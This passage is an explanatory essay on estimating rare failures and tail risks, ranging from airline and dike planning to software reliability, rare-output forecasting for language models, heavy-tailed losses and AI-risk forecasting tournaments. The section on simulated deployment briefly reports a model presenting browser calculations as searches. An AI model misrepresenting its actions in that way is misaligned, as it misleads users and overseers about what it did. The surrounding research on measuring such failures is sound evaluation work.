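Delage and colleagues also proved that the mean-value decision is sometimes distributionally robust, so an airline that plans for the average can get the same protection as one that looks for the best decision under the worst distribution. The theorem applies when the planner is risk-neutral, caring only about expected profit, and when the uncertainty affects only the profits and costs in the objective, not the constraints the plan must respect.

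The proof starts from the fact that the airline can wait until it knows the profit on each route before assigning its aircraft. For any fixed assignment, total profit is linear in the route profits. The airline picks the most profitable assignment, so its profit is the maximum of several linear functions. Such a maximum is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards or is straight.

By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, the average of h is never less than h at the average:

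E[h(x, ξ)] ≥ h(x, E[ξ])

Variation in profits can therefore help the airline but never hurt it. With the flexible aircraft, it earns $12m on average before the extra cost if route B alternates between $6m and $14m, but only $10m if route B always earns $10m. The worst distribution with a given mean is the one with no variation, so a planner who prepares for the worst distribution solves the mean-value problem.

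The ambiguity set must include the distribution with no variation, which it does if it fixes the mean and only places upper limits on spread, such as a maximum variance. Delage explains that if a distribution satisfies such limits, so does any version of it squeezed towards its mean. If the planner is unsure of the mean, it can prepare for the worst mean in a plausible range and still ignore the rest of the distribution. Delage concludes that estimating the mean accurately matters more than estimating the distribution accurately. Birge, in *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs*, had earlier identified other conditions under which a simple deterministic method gives the same decisions as a stochastic one.

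A robust decision can still miss an opportunity. The cheap aircraft is the robust choice because it earns $10m under every distribution, whereas the flexible one could earn as little as $9m after its extra cost. But if route B's profits did swing between the extremes, the airline would give up $1m a year by buying the cheap aircraft. Delage and colleagues therefore needed the regret calculation as well as the theorem. A risk-averse airline could not rely on the theorem at all, because it would dislike the swings themselves.

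### Why the result reverses for a dike

Many safeguards have a capacity, and damage begins only when the load exceeds it. Consider an invented 4 m dike. The highest surge of the year is 2.94 m in 99 years out of 100 and 8.94 m in the remaining year. The mean is:

0.99 × 2.94 m + 0.01 × 8.94 m = 3 m

The sea overtops the dike once a century on average, but a planner who uses the mean sees a metre to spare and expects no damage. If each flood costs $10bn, the same as a failure at the operator's facility, the expected loss is $100m a year. If raising the dike to 9 m cost $30m a year, a planner with the full distribution would raise it and the mean-value planner would not. The VSS would be $70m a year.

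Variation is harmful here because the planner gains nothing from a low surge. A year with a surge of 2.94 m causes no less damage than one with a surge of 3 m, so it cannot offset the year in which the sea reaches 8.94 m. The airline could switch to whichever route was more profitable, but a dike has the same height every year. For a given mean, assuming no variation was therefore the most pessimistic choice for the airline, but it is the most optimistic choice for the dike planner.

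The planner also learns very little about the danger from the mean alone. The surge would still average 3 m if slightly more than a quarter of years had no surge and the rest had one just above 4 m. The sea would then overtop the dike in nearly three years out of four.

The contrast extends well beyond dikes and airlines. According to *Expected Objective Value of a Stochastic Linear Program and the Degree of Uncertainty of Parameters*, under certain conditions the expected objective value never falls as uncertainty about the objective's coefficients grows, and never rises as uncertainty about the constraints' limits grows. The maritime planner faced uncertain link capacities, which are constraint limits, so the first result did not apply to its mean-value plan.

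When the uncertainty is in the constraints, the worst distribution can look much like the dike's. *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025) gives the example of a seller who loses money when demand falls below the stock ordered. In one version, ordinary demand is above the stock, and the worst distribution puts a small probability on demand falling equally far below the stock and the rest on ordinary demand.

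A planner facing uncertain constraints might try to avoid probabilities by preparing for the worst case. *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization* (Bertsimas and Goyal) shows that if the possible values and their probabilities are symmetric around a central point, the worst-case cost of this robust plan is at most twice the expected cost of the best stochastic plan. If the possible values are not symmetric, the ratio between the two costs has no upper limit.

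Tail risks are rarely symmetric. The odds against an extreme surge at the dike are 99 to 1, but a purely robust planner would raise the dike at any price below $10bn a year, the damage in the worst year. If raising it cost $1bn a year, this planner would pay ten times the expected loss from leaving it alone. Neither the mean nor the worst case is a reliable guide in cases like this, so information about the chance of an extreme surge can be worth a lot.

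### The cap for the facility

The operator's cost has no such threshold in p, so a reliable average is enough, but the average of 0.208% depends on weights that may be guesses. The airline studies started from usable estimates of average profit, but the average is often the hardest thing to establish for a tail risk.

If the operator abandons the weights and claims only that p lies between 0.01% and 1%, it can still calculate the worst-case regret of the choice it would make without a model. Regret from buying the safeguard is greatest if p is 0.01%, because the safeguard then prevents the least harm, and regret from not buying it is greatest if p is 1%.

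| Yearly price of the safeguard | Choice without a model | Worst value of p for that choice | Most a model could be worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | Buy | 0.01% | $20.2m − $1m = $19.2m |
| $20m | Do not buy | 1% | $100m − $40m = $60m |
| $1m | Buy | 0.01% | $1.2m − $1m = $0.2m |
| $1m | Do not buy | 1% | $100m − $21m = $79m |

An operator that would otherwise buy the $20m safeguard should reject any model of p that costs more than $19.2m a year. One that would otherwise go without the safeguard can rule out a model on price only if it costs $60m or more. Both caps are higher than the EVPI of $12m because only the EVPI depends on the weights. For the $1m safeguard, the cap for an operator that would otherwise buy is so low that few serious studies would be worth their price. Unless the operator needs p for some other decision, it should buy the $1m safeguard without estimating p.

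Another advantage of the buyer's cap is that it does not depend on the upper limit on p. If p could be as high as 10%, the cap for an operator that does not buy the $20m safeguard would rise from $60m to $780m a year, while the buyer's cap would stay at $19.2m. An operator that buys can therefore limit its modelling budget without knowing how high p might be, but one that declines needs a defensible upper limit on p before it can calculate a useful cap.

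Such a limit is hard to get from past records. In the dike example, there is a 61% chance that 50 years of measurements would contain no 8.94 m surge. The planner would then have 50 identical readings of 2.94 m and might build an ambiguity set that allowed no surge above 4 m. The planner would calculate a worst-case regret of zero for leaving the dike alone and conclude that a better model of the sea was not worth building.

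## How much data does an estimate of a rare failure need?

If an 8.94 m surge came in one year out of ten, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. So if the dike planner has 50 years of records without one, he can be fairly sure that such surges come less than once a decade. But a record like this is also likely if they come once a century, so he cannot conclude from it that they are rarer than once a century.

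### The rule of three

The same reasoning gives a general limit. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they keep satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

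p ≈ 3/n

This is the **rule of three**, which gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p. For the dike planner, the bound is 3/50, or 6% of years. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the rule to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30. They recommend it to surgeons, who may have had no disasters only because they have done few operations.

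The operator's safeguard breaks even at a yearly failure probability of 0.25%. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.25%, the operator needs 3/0.0025 = 1,200 failure-free years of operation. That would take 12 years with a hundred identical facilities, but far too long to be useful with only one. Running unprotected for 1,200 years would also cost $25bn in expected losses, at the operator's current average of $20.8m a year.

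Even a facility that is safe enough will often fail this test. If p were 0.1%, the operator would be right to decline the safeguard, but the facility would have only a 30% chance of running for 1,200 years without a failure. After one failure, the operator would need a total of about 1,900 years to support the same claim.

Estimating p takes far more data than putting a limit on it. When failures are rare, the typical error of an estimate, as a share of p, is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. An estimate with a typical error of 10% therefore needs about 100 failures. If p is 0.01%, observing that many takes about a million facility-years.

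The rule of three gives a pessimistic limit, and analysts go wrong when they use it as an estimate. After 100 failure-free years the limit is 3%, three times the operator's pessimistic figure. An operator that used 3% as its value of p would pay up to $240m a year for the safeguard. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. Suppose a system fails if either of two independent parts fails, and each part has passed all 1,000 of its tests. Adding the two limits of 0.3% gives 0.6% for the system, but pairing the tests gives 1,000 failure-free trials of the whole system and a limit of 0.3%.

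### Testing for very high reliability

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets than the operator's. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such software. A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10 copies, about as many as budgets usually allowed, they would wait 114,000 years.

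Developers fix bugs as they test, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether extrapolating the improvement could replace some of the testing. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the developers removed one bug and under 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

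Butler and Finelli argue that combining several programs written by separate teams does not avoid the problem, because testers cannot confirm that the programs fail independently. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 missions and failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion missions. To confirm independence at that rate, testers would have to observe the joint failures.

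They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested on them quickly. If a system receives one input an hour and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 32 years. If it receives one input a month, the wait falls to 16 days. A flight-control computer handles at least 10 inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

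Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". A rule of thumb from his 1993 work with Lorenzo Strigini is that a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running as long again. This follows if every value of p was equally likely at first, because the chance of n more trials without failure after the first n is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1). On that assumption, an operator would need about 9,900 years without a failure to be 99% sure of another 100.

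The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| The facility fails in less than 1% of years | 300 years |
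| The facility fails in less than 0.25% of years | 1,200 years |
| The facility fails in less than 0.01% of years | 30,000 years |
| Self-driving cars kill fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Flight software fails in less than one 10-hour mission in a billion | 30 billion hours, or 3.4 million years |
| An AI model fails in less than one conversation in 10 million | 30 million conversations |

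### Using part of a prior

An operator that only wants to minimise expected cost needs the average of p to be below 0.25%, rather than 95% confidence. If it starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, the average falls below 0.25% after about 400 failure-free years. If it instead starts by giving its two accounts of the facility equal weight, 115 years are enough, because a facility with a p of 1% would probably have failed by then. But this second calculation assumes that p is either 0.01% or 1%.

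Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed **conservative Bayesian inference (CBI)** for assessors who cannot defend a complete prior. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), it is hard to get a prior that captures all of an assessor's beliefs about a failure probability and nothing else. With CBI, the assessor states only the beliefs they can support. The analyst then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the most conservative result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

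Suppose the operator is willing to say only that it is 80% confident that p is at most 0.01%. The other 20% of the weight could be on any higher value, including certain failure. After n failure-free years, the worst-case average of p is:

max over q of [θε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

ε is 0.01%, θ is the 80% confidence, and q is the value of p that gets the remaining 20% of the weight. With no record, the worst q is 100% and the average is about 20%. With a record of 35 years without a failure, the worst q is only about 3% and the average is just below 0.25%. A facility with a much higher p would almost certainly have failed already, and a much lower p would add little to the average.

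| Initial confidence that p is at most 0.01% | Failure-free years until the worst-case average is below 0.25% | Worst value for the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35 | 3.0% |
| 50% | 116 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 299 | 0.6% |
| 0% | No record is long enough | 100% |

CBI reduces the data needed only because the operator starts with some confidence. It does not help an operator who starts with none, because that operator's stated beliefs allow a prior that is certain of a bad outcome, and no record without failures will change that prior. The 80% confidence must therefore come from something other than the operating record, such as an analysis of the design. If the engineers who supply that figure are overconfident, the result is no longer conservative.

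The calculation also treats each year as an independent trial. A facility that has had the same staff and mild weather for 35 years has had fewer than 35 independent tests. The two 2022 papers extend CBI to tests whose results may be correlated. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software with no failures so far will keep running without failure.

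### Sampling conversations with an AI model

AI developers can collect trials much faster than the operator of a facility, because they can run a model on many inputs at once and a harmful answer in a test usually hurts nobody. But a widely used model receives far more inputs than any test includes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent in use.

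OpenAI tested how far direct sampling can go in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model and replaced its last reply in each with one written by a new model. They counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and checked these predictions against real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

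OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction from simulated deployment was off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

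A larger sample would not have fixed the biggest error in the predictions for GPT-5.4. The model was predicted to use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the live one.

### Forecasting from near misses

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three distributions, whatever distribution the individual values have. An analyst can therefore fit a curve to the highest values on record and extend it to higher ones. To do this, the analyst needs a measurement of how close each trial came to failure, not just a record of whether it failed.

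Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found such a quantity for AI models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on another. The **elicitation probability** of a query is the chance that the model's output shows the behaviour in question. Many queries that look harmless after one attempt have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

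The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test query.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as the query becomes more dangerous.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

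The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase halves the number of zeros in 1/p.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query in that number exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

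A developer that tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful output. But the forecast is that a deployment 100 times larger will include a query that produces harmful output one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk across a deployment, which can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

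*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, estimated how often a model would produce one specific token (a word or piece of a word) on artificially generated prompts. Jones and colleagues later extended the idea to whole behaviours.

In the main test, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured how likely four Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a larger set would produce that answer, and compared this method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

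Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model without a safeguard it needs.

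The forecasts that missed seem to have missed badly. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer that sees only one forecast can't tell whether that forecast is one of the misses.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it and that users may find new applications for a more capable one. They checked deployments with at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas real deployments can have billions of queries. They also note that a line fitted to only ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

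### Rare kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on user-written prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

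The forecast error has three sources. Random variation in the test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true scores may also curve away from the line in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of input that is missing from the test. The dike planner has the same problem, since no curve through 50 identical readings of 2.94 m would predict a surge of 8.94 m.

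This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. They generated the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so their test sets were probably less likely to miss a whole category of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum doubt that a better formula could solve the problem when scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, so they propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

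Training a model to be predictable can make it more dangerous. In one version of the password game, which had no constraint against raising the risk, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks changes that would raise a risk score directly. Schwarzer and Niekum have tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards.

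### Making rare failures common in tests

Another way to save data is importance sampling, which makes failures more frequent in the test and then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. Answers are sampled from the unsafe version, and each is weighted by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

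Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. They also found that trying each question once can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when they took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. They also used extreme value theory to extend their estimates to new questions, which let them measure harm directly instead of using the specific phrases and keywords that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on.

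*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that searches for the kinds of input on which a model tends to fail, samples more of them, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. For models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs, the estimates have a typical relative error of about 1%. Direct sampling would need about 10,000 failures to be that precise, which would take about 100 million trials at a failure rate of 0.01%.

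Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme responses, and generate similar prompts from those. If each of four stages keeps the top tenth, the final group represents one prompt in 10,000. They studied extremely long or repetitive replies, and estimated some of the probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so they could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

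Provoking severe failures on purpose could be dangerous even during a test, for example if the system can act outside the test. Schwarzer and Niekum chose extrapolation partly for this reason.

These sampling methods also need a reference distribution of inputs to correct for how the samples were chosen. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and their estimates vary substantially depending on which model they use. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against treating them as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

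## When does more modelling fail to make an estimate trustworthy?

The sampling methods above estimate how often a failure occurs. Expected loss also depends on what each failure costs, and the example has so far assumed that every failure at the operator's facility costs $10bn. Real losses vary, and for some hazards a few extreme cases account for most of the total loss. For those hazards, more data improves the estimate of expected loss very slowly or not at all.

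### Heavy tails

The **tail index**, k, measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme losses, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)ᵏ

Here m is the smallest possible loss. If k is 3, a loss ten times larger is a thousand times rarer, but if k is 1 it is only ten times rarer. A low index means a heavy (or "fat") tail. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail, with only 0.13% of outcomes more than three standard deviations above the mean (Conte and Kelly, 2021).

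The table compares three Pareto distributions for the cost of a failure at the facility, all with an average of $10bn.

| Tail index | Median loss | Share of the expected loss that comes from the costliest 1% of failures | Data needed to halve the typical error of a sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8.4bn | 5% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | $5.3bn | 22% | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | $1.7bn | 66% | About 2,000 times as much |

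Suppose the index is 1.1 and the operator has records of 50 failures at similar facilities. There is a 61% chance that the records include none of the costliest 1% of all such failures, and their expected average would then be only about $3.5bn. A single failure from that 1% would cost $660bn on average and add about $13bn to the average of the 50.

If the index is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of the recorded losses is still finite, but it tends to rise as more losses are recorded and never settles. With an index of 0.5, ten times as much data typically gives an average about ten times as high.

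Knowing an upper limit on the loss is more useful here than having a longer record. Suppose the index is 0.5, the smallest loss is $1bn, and damage stops growing at some limit. If the limit is $10bn, a failure costs $5.3bn on average, and if it is $100bn, the average is $19bn. At the operator's average p of 0.208%, the $20m safeguard pays for itself when a failure costs more than about $12bn on average, which requires a limit above about $42bn. Engineers might be able to determine whether the limit is that high from the amount of hazardous material on site and the number of people living nearby. The operator could also lower the limit by storing less material. Insurance would reduce what the operator pays but not the damage itself.

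### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that some risks have heavy tails even when the underlying process does not, because nobody knows how variable the process is. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit that they were certain to have in the future. The poorer they might be in the future, the more that unit is worth to them. According to his **dismal theorem**, the amount is infinite under these assumptions:

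- People must estimate the spread of future consumption from a finite number of observations, and nothing they knew beforehand rules out a very large spread.
- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.
- The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

If people knew its spread, the logarithm of consumption could follow a normal distribution, and extreme poverty would be vanishingly rare. Because they have to average over many possible spreads, it follows a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution instead. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough.

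The third assumption depends on how risk-averse people are. Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, and Weitzman suggests a value of 2, at which halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. Suppose the natural logarithm of consumption falls 20 below today's level in one very bad outcome and 21 below in another. If the probability density is inversely proportional to the 11th power of that drop, the second outcome is about 42% less likely than the first, but an extra unit of consumption is worth more than seven times as much in it. Each further step down adds more than the last to the expected value of an extra unit, so that expected value is infinite.

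A fall of 20 units would leave people with about one 485-millionth of today's consumption, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, based on the value of avoiding the end of civilisation, expressed as a multiple of consumption per head. This makes the result finite, but the result depends heavily on that multiple. The table shows what share of its consumption a society would give up to avoid a 0.5% chance of such a catastrophe. Weitzman gives the 83% figure, and the other two follow from his formulas.

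| Value of avoiding catastrophe, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

More climate research could change the 0.5%, but it would not tell anyone which multiple to use.

William Nordhaus, another economist, made the best-known reply. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft close to his later article *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he objects to the assumption about value. That assumption implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of impact. He also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If no available measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes do not help anyone choose between measures.

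Nordhaus then checked whether real economic disasters have tails heavy enough for the theorem to apply, using ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for falls of more than roughly 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculates that with an index of 3, the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

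The margin is smaller than this suggests. With the tail index defined as above, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite once the coefficient reaches the index itself. For the worst disasters, that threshold is about 2.4, not far above Weitzman's coefficient of 2. The data also come from single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it during a collapse.

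The two economists also disagree about whether physics limits the possible damage. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, and he says the theorem no longer applies with such a limit. Weitzman had already replied that a limit on temperature would not limit the harm, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. In his view, the only legitimate way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

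Nordhaus's draft suggests a practical test. A planner decides how far from a fault to allow building, counting only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year. The planner then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance settles at, say, 100 metres, there is no need to model rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, further modelling will not find a best distance, and the planner needs some other reason to stop.

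### The chance that the argument is wrong

A claimed limit on losses is only as good as the argument behind it, and so is a very low estimate of p. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

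Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

Nearly all of this total comes from the second term. If the analysts worked for another year and cut their own figure to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.1%, but it would fall by about half if reviewers halved the chance of a flaw.

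The operator's estimate has the same form if the 0.01% figure comes from the engineers' main argument and there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong. If the risk is 1% when the argument is wrong, the average is 0.208%. Proving that the risk is zero when the argument is right would only reduce the average to 0.2%, while reducing the chance of a flaw to 10% would reduce it to about 0.11%.

Flaws in scientific papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

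They also describe a case from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

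When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the 1999 figure. A flawed argument can therefore still have a correct conclusion, and P(X|not A) may be tiny. Ord and colleagues concede that few people have any idea what value to give it. The 1 in 1,000 in their example is an assumption, so the formula is more useful for finding weaknesses in an estimate than for producing a new one.

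Considering the chance of an error in the reasoning is especially useful when a report gives an extremely small number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, below one in 10⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning is so much larger than this that lowering the estimate to one in 10⁵⁰ would not make anyone safer.

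Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so an unknown flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower. This matters much less for ordinary probabilities. If the estimate is 10%, a small chance of error barely changes the overall probability.

Adding a second, independent argument can help much more than refining the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. It argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made them easier to rule out, and that if both claims were wrong, dangerous ones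 would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The gain depends on the arguments being independent, and independence was also the difficulty with Butler and Finelli's separately written programs. If one argument in 10,000 shares a hidden flaw with its partner, the total is about one in ten million, far above two in a billion. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations. They also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another, as devil's advocate, tries to demonstrate danger, and that each criticise the other's work.

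An estimate can be wrong, however precise the calculation, if the model leaves out a failure path. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy, although its designers had predicted between four and eight. They had overlooked a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. More precise calculations of the reactions already in the model would not have revealed the mistake.

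Analysts can sometimes find such gaps by testing a model on smaller and more common accidents. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of £1bn or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford suggests that we may learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which we can observe. This works only if large and small disasters have similar causes.

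### Disagreement that study does not narrow

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, has twice asked experts who disagree about catastrophic risks from AI to share evidence and criticise each other's reasoning.

The first attempt ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts in particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

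Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers hoped the superforecasters and experts would converge, but they did not. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 2.1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would do most to change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best cruxes was expected to close only about one percentage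 point of the 20-point gap.

The groups were much closer on longer timescales. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered a wider range of harms, including very low well-being, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon serious harm might come.

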